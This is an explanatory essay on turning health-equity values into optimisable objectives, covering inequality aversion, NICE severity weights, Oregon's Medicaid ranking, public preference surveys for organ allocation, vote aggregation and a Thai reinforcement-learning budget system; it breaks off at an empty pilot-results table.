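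This substantially changes what the number means. Suppose one patient would gain 9 years from a bed and another would gain 4. At an aversion of 0, the formula gives the bed to the first patient. At 1, the best policy is a fair coin toss, whatever the two gains are. At 2, the first patient's chance drops to 40%, so the patient who would gain less is more likely to get the bed. The same aversion of 2 was only just enough to change the choice between the two plans above. The notation is also easy to misread, because Pardeshi and colleagues enter 1 minus the inequality aversion, so a setting of 1 in their formula means no aversion.

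Atkinson's function depends on ratios. If two groups with 60 and 70 healthy years each gained ten, it would show less inequality, because 70 and 80 are proportionally closer than 60 and 70. An alternative named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm depends on absolute gaps and would show no change. Neither measure is wrong, but a ministry that promised to "reduce health inequality" would have succeeded by Atkinson's measure and not by Kolm's.

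### Who gains and who loses from a decision

The health economist Richard Cookson and colleagues developed *distributional cost-effectiveness analysis* to apply this reasoning to funding decisions. An analyst first estimates the lifetime health of each group, such as the richest and poorest fifths of a country. The analyst then divides a programme's benefits among the groups, allowing for who has the illness, who comes forward and who responds to treatment. Finally, the analyst subtracts each group's share of the opportunity cost and puts the result into a social welfare function.

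Suppose a screening programme produces 120 QALYs for the better-off group and 60 for the worse-off group, because better-off people are more likely to attend. Its funding is taken from community clinics that would have produced 50 QALYs for the better-off group and 100 for the worse-off group. The net effect is +70 for the better off and −40 for the worse off. The programme would pass an ordinary analysis because it gains 30 QALYs overall.

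With the groups at 70 and 60 healthy years, a small gain to the worse-off group counts (70 ÷ 60)^ε times as much as the same gain to the other. The programme fails once this weight passes 70 ÷ 40 = 1.75, at an inequality aversion (ε) of about 3.6. That threshold depends heavily on how much health each group loses when the clinics close. If each lost 75 QALYs, the programme would pass until ε reached about 7.1. Health systems often don't know which services lose funding when they pay for something new, let alone who used them, so estimating these losses is probably the weakest part of the method.

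### NICE's severity multipliers

England already uses simpler equity weights. The March 2026 edition of NICE's manual treats all QALYs as equal by default but lets committees give more weight to treatments for severe conditions. Severity means the future health that patients lose under current care, compared with people of the same age and sex in the general population.

| Weight on each QALY gained | Share of future QALYs lost | Number of future QALYs lost |
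|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

The higher weight applies if the two measures give different weights or if a figure falls exactly on the boundary between two weights. *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) repeats these weights in a September 2026 update and illustrates the calculation with patients aged 20. In full health, they would live to 80 and have 60 more QALYs. With the condition, they will live to 70 at a quality weight of 0.5, which gives 25 QALYs. They lose 35 QALYs, or 58% of their future health.

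A loss of 35 QALYs would get a weight of 1.7, but Wailoo leaves out discounting to keep the illustration simple. Real appraisals discount at 3.5%, which reduces the loss to about 13 QALYs and the weight to 1.2. At 1.5%, the loss would be about 22 QALYs and the weight would return to 1.7. Changing the discount rate would therefore also change whose illness counts as severe. NICE's new value set matters less here because NICE expects most severity weightings to stay the same.

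The calculation ignores past health. The man of 50 gets no extra weight for his childhood illness, while the woman of 80 gets a weight of 1.7 because she will lose all her remaining health. A fair innings approach would count past health, giving more weight to the man and less to the woman.

A weight of 1.7 in effect raises NICE's threshold range to between £42,500 and £59,500 per QALY. The QALYs that other patients lose as a result carry no extra weight, even if those patients are severely ill. NICE monitors this loss through the average weight across its decisions, which has stayed close to the average under the previous scheme, a bonus for treatments that extended life for people near death. If the average falls below 1.10 for two quarters running, NICE will investigate. This check keeps the total loss to other patients roughly where it was, but it can't show that 1.7 is the right weight.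 A public dialogue for NICE recommended testing whether the three weights match what people value.

Copying these weights into an allocation system would produce a different policy from NICE's. A system dividing a whole budget would apply them to everyone, including the patients who lose services. It would also need a rule for devices and diagnostic tests, because the weights don't yet apply to them and committees consider severity in discussion instead. If the system followed the table literally, a dying patient's QALY would count as 1.7 when it came from a drug and 1 when it came from a device.

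For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE weights QALYs by the size of the patient's gain instead of by severity. The weight is 1 for gains of up to 10 QALYs per patient and rises to 3 for gains of 30 or more. Thirty QALYs for one such patient therefore count as 90, while one QALY each for thirty patients with an ordinary, milder illness counts as 30. The history of a list in Oregon helps explain why a health system might depart this far from simply adding up QALYs.

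### Oregon's list and the tooth caps

In 1989 Oregon's legislature wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents. It planned to pay for this by covering fewer services instead of fewer people, and it created a Health Services Commission to rank the services. DiPrete and Coffman, in their insider account *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, report that hundreds of specialists judged how well treatments worked and 1,001 residents answered a survey on how badly various symptoms would affect their health.

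The first list, in 1990, used a formula to rank treatments by what was effectively their estimated cost per QALY, from lowest to highest.

In 1991, the physician David Hadorn published some of the list's figures. Capping a tooth cost about $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years, so it scored 38 ÷ (0.08 × 4) = 119. Surgery for appendicitis cost $5,744 and improved quality of life by 0.97 for 48 years, so it scored 123. Tooth capping's lower score placed it slightly above an operation that saves lives. The ranking follows from these figures, because the price of one operation would cap about 150 teeth, and the combined benefit of those caps is slightly larger than the benefit of the operation.

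Both the doctors and the lay members on the commission rejected the list. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) reported that thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked far above cystic fibrosis. DiPrete and Coffman describe the thumb-sucking entry as treatment for misaligned teeth, so it was more serious than it sounds. They conclude that although such a formula can price a remedy, it doesn't measure how important it is to treat the condition.

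Researchers have argued ever since about whether the principle failed or only the data. The data were poor. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, compared the 1990 list with published economic studies and found a rank correlation of −0.08, so the list bore almost no relation to cost-effectiveness as other researchers measured it. Errors in the weights for minor conditions are especially damaging because a system multiplies them by the large number of people who have those conditions. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, cite a survey in which people rated life with a pea-sized, mostly painless cyst on the hand at 92 out of 100. Taken literally, that rating implies that curing 13 people of such cysts would do more good than saving one person's life for the same length of time.

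Hadorn thought that better data would not have fixed the list, because people follow a *rule of rescue*, giving patients in danger of dying more priority than cost-effectiveness would justify. Others replied that an analyst could build this priority into the weights. For example, someone might rate an illness halfway between death and full health, yet prefer saving 25 lives to curing 100 people of it. That preference implies that, for allocation, the illness should have a weight of at least 0.75 rather than 0.5.

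Baron and Ubel suspected that part of the objection was a mistake. They asked 70 people online to rate 16 treatments with the costs shown, then showed each person a ranking based on their own ratings. People who revised the ranking tended to move expensive treatments with large benefits up, as if they were now ignoring cost. But the tendency was slight, with correlations of about 0.1, and 23 of the 70 changed nothing. The effect seems too weak to explain why every commissioner objected.

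For its second attempt, the Commission sorted services into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Treatment that prevents death from an acute illness and brings full recovery came top, followed by maternity care, and treatment that does little for anyone came last. The Commission then ordered the services within each category by expected benefit and cost. The Oregon Health Services Commission acknowledges in *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) that commissioners then moved individual items by hand. The Office of Technology Assessment found in its *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), written for Congress, that the calculated benefit had little influence on the final order. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the list had 709 entries and the legislature voted enough money to cover the first 587, so surgery for a slipped disc, at number 588, was not covered.

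Federal lawyers then objected that the survey might have introduced prejudice against disabled people into the ranking, contrary to the Americans with Disabilities Act. They made the Commission remove the survey answers and rely on whether a treatment prevented death and what it cost. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the commissioners then used their own judgement to bring back much of what the public had told them. The legal remedy thus moved suspect values from the data into the commissioners' judgement, where they were harder to inspect.

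Oregon returned to a formula in 2006, though a very different one. It adds up scores for lost healthy life, suffering, effects on other people, the vulnerability of those affected and, for some categories, the prevention of complications. It multiplies the sum by the treatment's effectiveness, the need for medical care and a category weight, which is 100 for maternity care and 5 for conditions that clear up without treatment. Cost is used only to break ties. The State of Oregon's *Prioritization Methodology* still allows adjustments by hand. The new order looked quite different from the old one, but DiPrete and Coffman expected almost the same services to go unfunded at the same budget, because only changes near the funding line affect what patients get.

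### When a limit works better than a weight

Oregon's commissioners could have kept their first formula and given life-saving treatment a larger weight, but with any finite weight, enough small benefits can still outweigh a large one. On the 1990 figures, one appendicitis operation does as much good as about 146 tooth cappings. If saving a life counted ten times as much, matching the operation would take about 1,460 cappings, and an optimiser covering a large enough population would have that many to choose from.

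A *limit* is a requirement that can't be overridden, however large the total benefit of doing so. The specification could require that nobody goes without effective emergency surgery while the programme pays for tooth caps, that every district keeps a clinic, or that race never changes a patient's priority. Some of these limits express rights, which would offer little protection if a large enough total benefit could override them. Others express an equity goal that could be either a limit or a score, and existing work on regional budgets in Thailand uses a score.

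Limits can keep a district clinic open for three patients a week, however much good its nurses could do elsewhere, and the budget may be too small to meet several limits at once. Rosenfeld and Xu add that limits which equalise benefits do not require those benefits to be large. A system required only to equalise health across districts could do so by treating everyone equally badly, so it still needs something to maximise.

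The officials writing the objective could ask whether they would ever break a rule in return for enough health elsewhere. If they would, and can say roughly how much, the rule is a weight. If no realistic gain would persuade them, it is a limit, and the operator should still calculate how much health is lost by keeping it, by running the optimiser with and without the limit and comparing total health. A council may accept losing 5 QALYs a year to keep a remote clinic open but reconsider if the loss is 500.

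## Asking people what they value and combining the answers

A ministry that doesn't want to invent the weights in an objective can ask the public. *Preference elicitation* means asking people structured questions to infer the weights they place on competing outcomes. *Aggregation* means combining many people's differing weights or rankings into one.

### Questions about patients and questions about results

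Most studies describe two patients and ask people who should come first. Many are about kidney transplants, because far more people need a transplant than there are donated kidneys. *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, describes a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues for a kidney exchange, a programme that swaps donors between patients whose own donors don't match them. Freedman's team showed people pairs of invented patients who differed in features such as age and health. They used the answers to estimate how much each feature counted, then used the estimates as weights in the matching algorithm. They also asked which features were appropriate to use, such as age, and which were not, such as race.

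The estimates come from a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B) = Σ weight of each feature × (A's value − B's value)

In a hypothetical example, 73% of people choose a patient who would gain ten more years of life than an otherwise identical patient. The log-odds of that choice are ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1, so each year has a weight of 0.1. If 73% also choose a patient with one more dependent child than an otherwise identical patient, a child has a weight of 1, the same as ten years of life.

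When people are asked what they value, their answers mix values with beliefs about facts. In the United States, officials have set weights for organ allocation using public exercises that ask which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, matters more. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, object that these questions concern the means of allocation rather than its ends. Someone who gives distance a large weight may simply believe that a long journey damages the organ. If the allocation system already predicts that damage from data, the weight counts the damage a second time.

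Zilberstein and colleagues instead ask which results people want from the whole system, and leave an optimiser to work out which patients to choose. Respondents then don't need to make medical predictions, and their answers can be used as an objective for the optimiser. But this approach doesn't reveal objections to how a system gets its results. Two policies could have the same survival figures even though one moved people with criminal records down the list, and a respondent who saw only the figures would have no reason to object. Questions about patients are therefore still useful for finding limits, even if questions about results are better for setting weights.

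### The heart-transplant study

The current US rules for donor hearts place patients in 68 tiers by urgency, blood match and distance, then order patients within each tier by waiting time. Experts wrote the tiers by hand, without a numerical objective, and the system is now under review. Zilberstein and colleagues worked with clinicians to choose six outcomes as possible objectives for a replacement.

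Each question in their survey showed two sets of results, and the respondent chose one or answered that the two were too close to call. One sample question offered 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year, along with 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities and changes in the other four outcomes. The results didn't have to be achievable, so the weights could still be used if the supply of hearts changed.

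The software starts with every possible set of weights and discards those that conflict with an answer. With only two outcomes, let w be the weight on life years and 1 − w the weight on survival. If a respondent prefers a gain of 0.2 of the scale in survival to a gain of 0.1 in life years, then 0.2(1 − w) > 0.1w, so w must be below 2/3. The next question tests the middle of the remaining range. If 30 questions don't narrow the weights enough, a second stage sorts samples of possible results and discards any that can't be the respondent's favourite. This stage has a proven limit on the expected number of questions, at least for people who answer consistently.

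The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions each, with a range from 17 to 74.

| Outcome | Scale | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival among patients still waiting | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
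| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance each heart travels (less is better) | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each weight is the value of moving across the full range of its scale, so 0.37 is the value of going from 5 life years per heart to 22. One more life year per heart is worth 0.37 ÷ 17 = 0.022, about as much as a rise of 3.9 percentage points in waiting-list survival.

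Each respondent then answered ten more questions, chosen at random. The weights estimated for that person predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding those marked "too close to call". Agreement rose to 91.2% when the team ignored errors of up to 0.1 in the score. That allowance is generous, because current practice and the best possible allocation differed by only 0.158 in the later simulation. Language models given respondents' written explanations did no better than the weights. Among the 13 people who wrote any, the best language model predicted 79.2% of answers, compared with 82.3% for the weights.

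Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a neural network to choose recipients. They used an optimiser with complete data on later donors and patients to compute the best allocation for January to March 2019, and trained the network to imitate its choices without those data. They then replayed April to December 2019 in a simulator.

| Result | Current rules | Always choosing the most life years | New policy | Perfect foresight |
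|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
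| Share of the best possible score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The new policy reached 0.95 of the best possible score, compared with 0.66 for the current rules. But a rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years reached 0.92 without using any survey answers, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the survey. Using the survey answers raised the transplant rate for disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients but reduced the life years gained per heart by about 0.1.

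The ratios also depend on each scale's arbitrary starting point. The new policy covers 84% of the distance from current practice to the best possible score, and the life-years rule covers 77%.

The team sent the survey to academic communities, and 14 of the 26 respondents had doctorates. It didn't sample patients or the general public, so the weights don't measure American public opinion. Another 22 people quit after about eight questions on average, and the team dropped their answers. If some of them quit because they found the trade-offs objectionable, the weights leave out views that were especially important to include.

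The averages also hide large disagreements. Someone whose weights were each one standard deviation from the mean, at 0.54 on life years and 0.08 on waiting-list survival, would accept a fall of about 20 points in survival to gain one more life year per heart. Someone with weights of 0.20 and 0.48 would accept a fall of just over one point.

The test replayed old records, so it can't show how hospitals would react to new rules or how today's patients would fare. The team also judged the policy by the same score they had trained it to raise. The life years are predictions from survival models that the team fitted to records from 1987 to 2022, a period that includes the test year.

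### What fixed weights buy and cost

The study assumes that a person's score is a weighted sum in which each outcome's weight stays the same at every level of that outcome. Zilberstein and colleagues support this choice by proving that if we assume only that people never prefer less of a good outcome to more, finding the result that best satisfies just two people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

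In the proof, two hypothetical people are each satisfied only by certain packages, all of which provide half of the outcomes. Knowing that someone likes one package doesn't help predict whether they like any other, so a method may in effect have to check every package to be sure of finding one that both people like. There are 20 such packages with six outcomes and 184,756 with 20 outcomes.

This result applies to the worst case and assumes that the answer must be exact, so it doesn't show that six outcomes are too many to study without fixed weights. It is a better argument against long lists of outcomes. With weighted sums, the minimum number of questions grows only roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes.

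Fixed weights make the survey short enough for people to finish and give a parliament six numbers to read and debate. They also make the answers easy to combine, because the policy that scores best on the average weights has the highest average score across respondents.

The drawback is that the weights fix the trade-off between any two outcomes, whatever their levels. On the mean weights, a fall of 5 percentage points in the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities lowers the score by 0.0075, and a gain of about four months of life per heart makes up for it. This holds whether the rate starts at 70% or 25%. A respondent who thinks the rate must never go below 50% can't express this, and the weights can't represent the increasing priority that Atkinson's formula gives people as they fall further behind. The check questions don't rule out such views, because the weights mispredicted a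 fifth of even the clear choices. Some of those errors may reflect thresholds, and others may reflect answers that would have been different the next day.

### Answers that change

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two kidney patients should come first. They repeated the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the details appeared. People gave the same answer about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs.

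Their two samples had only 30 and 82 people. A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that 6–20% of repeated answers changed, with more changes in harder cases. A model fitted to one session also became worse at matching the same person's later sessions. The 404 were those who kept returning, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks, so they may have been more careful than most.

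Keswani and colleagues ask which answer a system should follow when a person's earlier and later answers differ. Some participants came to rely on fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. A later answer deserves more weight if the person has reconsidered, but not if they were bored. A record of choices doesn't show which happened, but interviews show more. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two participants in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their minds about whether dependants should count. Another said working hours shouldn't matter, then began using them as a sign of a patient's quality of life after the transplant.

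Other people can't decide at all, so a survey that forces them to choose records preferences they don't have. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studies this indecision, using patients described by age, drinking and young dependants, because earlier work had concentrated on definite preferences. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes disagreement and hesitation as pervasive in the research, even in controlled experiments, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tests whether language models' choices show the same pattern.

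Random changes in people's answers partly cancel out in a large sample, but wording can still shift the average by pushing everyone in the same direction. Strand, Gustavsson and Tinghög (2025), in *Do Moral Views Change during a Crisis?*, asked 1,404 people in the UK how far they agreed with the three principles that guide Swedish health priorities. On a scale from 1 to 7, equal human dignity averaged 6.20, priority to need 5.58 and cost-effectiveness 4.84. Some participants first read that a natural catastrophe had left their country unable to treat everyone. This slightly raised support for need and slightly lowered support for the other two principles, but the order stayed the same.

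Wording had a larger effect than the crisis, accounting for 4–5% of the variation in support for need and for cost-effectiveness, while the crisis accounted for less than 1%. People supported distributing resources "according to needs" more than giving more to those with the most severe illnesses and the worst quality of life. But the two wordings may not express quite the same principle, since someone could think a patient with a milder but treatable illness has the greater need.

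Reading one sentence about an imaginary disaster is also a poor substitute for experiencing a crisis. *How German and Italian Laypeople Reason about Distributive Shortages during COVID-19* surveyed people during a real crisis and found that moral judgements differed between the two countries and between survey periods. A ministry that sets its weights from a survey taken during an epidemic should probably repeat the survey afterwards.

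People may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. In *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients*, Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog (2026) asked 25 Dutch citizens to think aloud while choosing who should have surgery first among patients with breast cancer, deafness or knee arthrosis. The instructions said that surgery wouldn't change how long anyone lived. Some participants deliberately ignored this for breast cancer because they didn't believe it. Others wanted to know about the patients' jobs and families, or reconsidered their earlier choices.

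A statistician who saw only the choices might conclude that the public gives cancer extra weight, when part of that weight reflected fear of death, which the survey had tried to exclude. An optimiser that added this weight to predicted survival would count the same deaths twice. The study had 25 participants, most of them highly educated, so it can show that this happens but not how often. A survey for a real system could guard against this problem by trying the questions aloud on a few people first, then repeating some of them later and in different words.

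### Nine residents and a million dollars

Even perfectly stable answers still need combining. Imagine that a panel of nine residents has to advise the region on its next million dollars, and that each resident scores the three programmes from 0 to 10:

| Residents | Child nutrition | Depression | Road safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who care most about children | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Three who care most about sudden deaths | 0 | 2 | 10 |
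| Two who care most about suffering | 0 | 10 | 4 |

*Averaging* adds up the scores, giving nutrition 40, road safety 38 and depression 34, so an optimiser puts the whole million into nutrition. If the two residents who care about suffering had given road safety 6 instead of 4, road safety would have won with 42. Averaging therefore depends on one person's 6 meaning the same as another's, which nobody can check. The heart-transplant study partly avoids this problem by making everyone's weights add up to the same total, but that is also a choice about how much each person's feelings count.

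*Voting* ignores how strongly people feel, and the winner can depend on how the votes are counted. If only first choices count, nutrition wins with four of the nine votes. In a ranked-choice vote, depression is eliminated first and its two votes transfer to road safety, which then beats nutrition five to four. In a Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, depression wins with 11 points against 8 for each of the others.

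A *moral parliament* gives seats to general moral outlooks and simulates a negotiation between them. In the version by Clatterbuck and colleagues, each person states how much they care about, for example, children compared with the elderly, or saving lives compared with improving them. Experts estimate how much of each project's benefit falls into each of these categories, and the software calculates how valuable the project is under each outlook. Users then pick one of eight decision rules.

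Under one of these rules, maximin, the parliament chooses the split that is best for its least satisfied member. For the panel, that split is about $364,000 each for nutrition and road safety and $273,000 for depression, which gives every resident a score of about 4.2. Another rule lets each member direct an equal share of the money, so nutrition gets $444,000, road safety $333,000 and depression $222,000. Maximin protects minorities, but it ignores how many people hold a view, so one resident with extreme tastes could redirect much of the budget.

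The parliament's main advantage is that it collects residents' values separately from the facts that experts supply, so the same values can be reused for a decision about vaccines or maternity care. The experts still have to make judgements that people could dispute, such as how much a project promotes autonomy. Clatterbuck and colleagues demonstrate the tool with six invented participants, so their results do not show what a real population would choose. They also assume that every project does the same total amount of good, which they call unrealistic.

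In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) proposes testing public opinion as evidence instead of counting it as votes. His method, *collective reflective equilibrium*, involves collecting the public's judgements about particular cases, comparing them with several ethical theories, and revising the judgements or the theories until they fit together. In his example, a rescuer can reach either a lifeboat with one person in it or a lifeboat with five. Of 109 people surveyed, 107 would save the five and two would toss a coin. Utilitarianism, which aims for the most total benefit, supports the majority's choice. So does contractualism, under which the right policy is the one people would choose if they didn't know which sailor they would be. Savulescu concludes that saving the greater number is a highly plausible policy.

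The answers in that case were nearly unanimous, so a method was hardly needed. On the panel, the three residents who care about sudden deaths would have to explain why a death in a crash is worse than a slower one, and might change their scores if they couldn't. If they found a good reason, the theories might have to change instead. Savulescu admits that it isn't clear how to decide whether the scores or the theories should change.

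The method may also make popular views too easy to justify. Savulescu reports strong public support for saving a younger person over an older one even when both would live equally long afterwards. Utilitarianism doesn't support this preference, so he adds an argument from desert, that the younger person has had less life and so deserves more. If researchers can always add another principle, they will be able to justify most popular views. He also notes that some East Asian societies show no preference for the young, so the same exercise could give different answers in different countries.

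In *citizens' deliberation*, the residents would hear evidence and argue with each other before making a recommendation. This can change the scores themselves. One of the four who favour nutrition might switch after learning that most of its benefit arrives in 30 years, and the kidney interviews suggest that being pressed for reasons changes some minds. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that deliberation is expensive, a representative group is hard to recruit, confident speakers from already influential groups can dominate, and the conclusions may be too specific to use again. They propose software as an alternative, so they have some reason to stress these problems, but anyone running a panel would have to deal with them.

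### When people still disagree

None of these methods shows that the losing side was wrong. The residents who care most about children and those who care most about suffering may all be sincere and well informed, and a count shows only which view had more support. Choosing the method fairly doesn't avoid the disagreement either, because each method favours a different programme and the residents can work out which one favours theirs. Boerstler and colleagues cite a related argument by Rogowski and John, that common ways of combining preferences may not lead to equitable or socially valuable outcomes. If most respondents are prejudiced against a group of patients, an accurate survey will carry that prejudice into the objective.

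Defenders can reply that the region has to spend the million dollars somehow, even without proof that its choice is right, and that a committee that consults nobody will rely on its own members' values. People often accept a result they voted against if they think the procedure was fair. This is a good reason to ask the public, but it doesn't give a survey of 26 volunteers the authority of an elected body. Clatterbuck and colleagues present their tool as only one input to a wider decision. That description is accurate only while officials weigh the result against other things, and it stops being accurate once an operator enters the average weights into a system that acts on them, because the survey results then determine the decision.

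Disagreement about weights may also matter less than it appears. In the heart-transplant simulation, the new policy beat the current rules on five of the six outcomes and did worse only on distance. Anyone who gives life years at least half as much weight as distance would prefer the new policy, whatever their other weights. Dividing the panel's million dollars is harder, because any change to the split leaves at least one group worse off by its own scores. The operator can run the optimiser on each group's weights and publish the resulting splits, but someone with the authority to decide still has to choose one.

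## Writing the values as an objective a system can optimise

Once officials have settled their priorities, someone has to express them mathematically, as a weighted sum, a goal with hard limits, or a *Pareto set*, which contains the options where doing better on one goal would mean doing worse on another. The same priorities can lead to different budgets depending on which form is chosen.

### One choice in three forms

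Suppose the region is choosing between three plans (the figures are invented):

| Plan | Total QALYs | QALYs for the poorest fifth | Score if the poorest fifth's QALYs count double | Score if they count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Mixed | 800 | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Villages | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 |

Under a *weighted sum*, the hospital plan scores highest when the weight on the poorest fifth is below 2.5, and the village plan scores highest when it is above. The mixed plan doesn't score highest at any weight, although many people would consider it a sensible compromise. A small change in the weight can also change the result abruptly. Raising it from 2.4 to 2.6 reduces the region's total by 300 QALYs, which a council that had debated only the weight might not expect.

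Weighted sums suit many small, similar decisions, such as which of several thousand mothers to phone this week. Nobody has time to consider each case, and a single score ranks them immediately.

A *goal with hard limits* might be to gain the most QALYs while giving the poorest fifth at least 150. That rule picks the mixed plan. Limits suit legal duties, staff numbers and minimum services, but a small change in a limit can cause a large change in the result. If the council raised the minimum from 180 to 181, the optimiser would switch to the village plan and lose 100 QALYs overall. If it raised the minimum to 301, no plan would qualify. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which limit to relax.

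A *Pareto set* would contain all three plans and leave the choice to people. It would exclude a fourth plan with 750 QALYs in total and 170 for the poorest fifth, because the mixed plan is better on both counts. A Pareto set suits an annual budget, which involves few decisions and gives the people accountable for them time to choose, but it is useless for weekly phone calls. The set also grows as officials add goals, because fewer plans are worse than another plan on every goal, and a long list gives a lot of influence to whoever labels one option "balanced".

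### The system for Thailand's Health Region 10

*Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious published attempt to solve the region's own problem. It describes a system for dividing money between nutrition, mental health, behavioural risks (such as drinking and smoking) and accident prevention in Health Region 10, which has 4.6 million people in five provinces of north-eastern Thailand.

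The system learns by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries out decisions, here in a simulator, receives a score for them and adjusts towards those that score better. Each quarter, a controller splits the budget between the four programmes, and a software agent for each programme chooses what to buy, such as school meals or depression screening. A coordinator then adjusts the plans to fit the limits. In the team's worked example, the four agents propose spending 128 million baht from a budget of 125 million, and their proposal also breaks a limit on inequality. The coordinator trims every programme, which reduces the total to 119 million and leaves 6 million unspent.

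The simulated residents decide whether to change their behaviour by weighing the benefits, their contacts' behaviour and their access to services against the cost and effort. The team tried 100,000 combinations of settings and kept the 1,000 that best reproduced the region's health records. The system then trained on 2,000 simulated five-year periods.

The search has three goals: DALYs averted, DALYs averted per baht, and equality between income groups. It produced a Pareto set of 127 options, from which Songserm and colleagues recommend one compromise. They describe the whole list as a starting point for discussion, not as instructions, and warn that officials may simply pick the option that averts the most DALYs.

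### Safety layers and the expert veto

Candidate plans had to pass three checks. One limited how far the system's policy could change in a single training step. Another required a plan to beat the region's historical policy even in the worst of 50 pessimistic scenarios. Finally, a committee of 15 experts could reject or modify the plan.

These checks stopped 47 of 2,000 candidates. Some put over 70% of the budget into one programme, and others assumed that 85% of people would take up a service when 63% had done so in the past. The experts also objected to coercive programmes and to services that rural clinics lacked the equipment to provide.

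When the team removed the safety checks, the system averted 2.3% more DALYs and scored better on cost and equality, so the unsafe version did better on every goal in the written objective. The objective did not include coercion or missing equipment, so only the checks could penalise a plan for either. An operator could write some of these objections into the next version of the objective as limits, which would leave the committee more time for unforeseen problems.

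It is unclear how many of the 47 rejections depended on the committee. In one breakdown, the committee accounts for 17 of them, while in another, 27 rejected plans had faults that only the committee detected. The difference matters to anyone considering replacing the experts with more software.

### The simulated results

The headline claim is that the recommended plan averts 34.1% more DALYs than historical policy. This result comes entirely from the simulator.

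| Plan, over five simulated years | Cost in billion baht | DALYs averted |
|---|---|---|
| Historical policy | 18.3 | 631,842 |
| Plan by a committee of 15 specialists | 19.2 | 732,158 |
| Recommended compromise | 18.7 | 847,293 |
| Most cost-effective option | 17.1 | 872,000 |
| Option with the most health | 23.4 | 912,000 |

The specialists, who met for three workshops, produced a plan that achieved almost half of the system's improvement over historical policy. Their plan is the fairer baseline, and the system's gain over it is 15.7%. Even this comparison favours the system, because it was trained on the simulator used to score both plans.

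The recommended compromise also costs 1.6 billion baht more than the most cost-effective option and averts about 25,000 fewer DALYs. Only its equality score can justify choosing it, but that score doesn't track the gap between rich and poor, as the formula below shows. Moving from the most cost-effective option to the one that averts the most DALYs would cost another 6.3 billion baht and avert 40,000 more, at about 158,000 baht each, compared with an average of about 20,000 for the cheaper option. A list of options is most useful when it shows differences like these.

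The 127 options are the best the search found, and better ones may exist. In another test, the team set the system to optimise health alone, and it averted 3.1% fewer DALYs than when it optimised all three goals. A thorough search for health alone should avert at least as many.

Some of the inputs also look wrong. Songserm and colleagues say the simulator's 460,000 people are 1% of the region's population, but they are 10%. If the software multiplied its results by 100 instead of 10, every total would be ten times too large, though the percentage differences between plans would not change. Each simulated person is connected to an average of 36,800 others, far more people than anyone knows, and these connections determine how new habits spread. The team also estimates that the four problems cause 2.48 million DALYs a year, or 54.1% of the region's total. That total would be about one healthy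 year lost per resident per year, roughly three times the world average.

The simulator did better when the team compared its predictions with three real programmes. For a crackdown on drink-driving and other alcohol offences, it predicted a 31.2% fall in accidents, experts predicted 42.1%, and the actual fall was 34.0%. It was also closer than the experts on salt consumption and mental health screening. The reported average errors are 12.4% for the simulator and 15.2% for the experts, but the individual results give about 11% and 25%, so the simulator's lead is larger than the team claims. But three programmes are a small sample. They ran between 2020 and 2022 and the training data went up to 2021, so that data may have included some of the effects the simulator was predicting.

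### The twelve-month pilot

The observed evidence comes from Yasothon, a province of 547,000 people, where officials adapted the system's quarterly plans and carried them out throughout 2023. The team compared Yasothon with neighbouring Roi Et, which has 1.3 million people and kept its usual policies.

| Outcome | Change in Yasothon | Change in Roi Et | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
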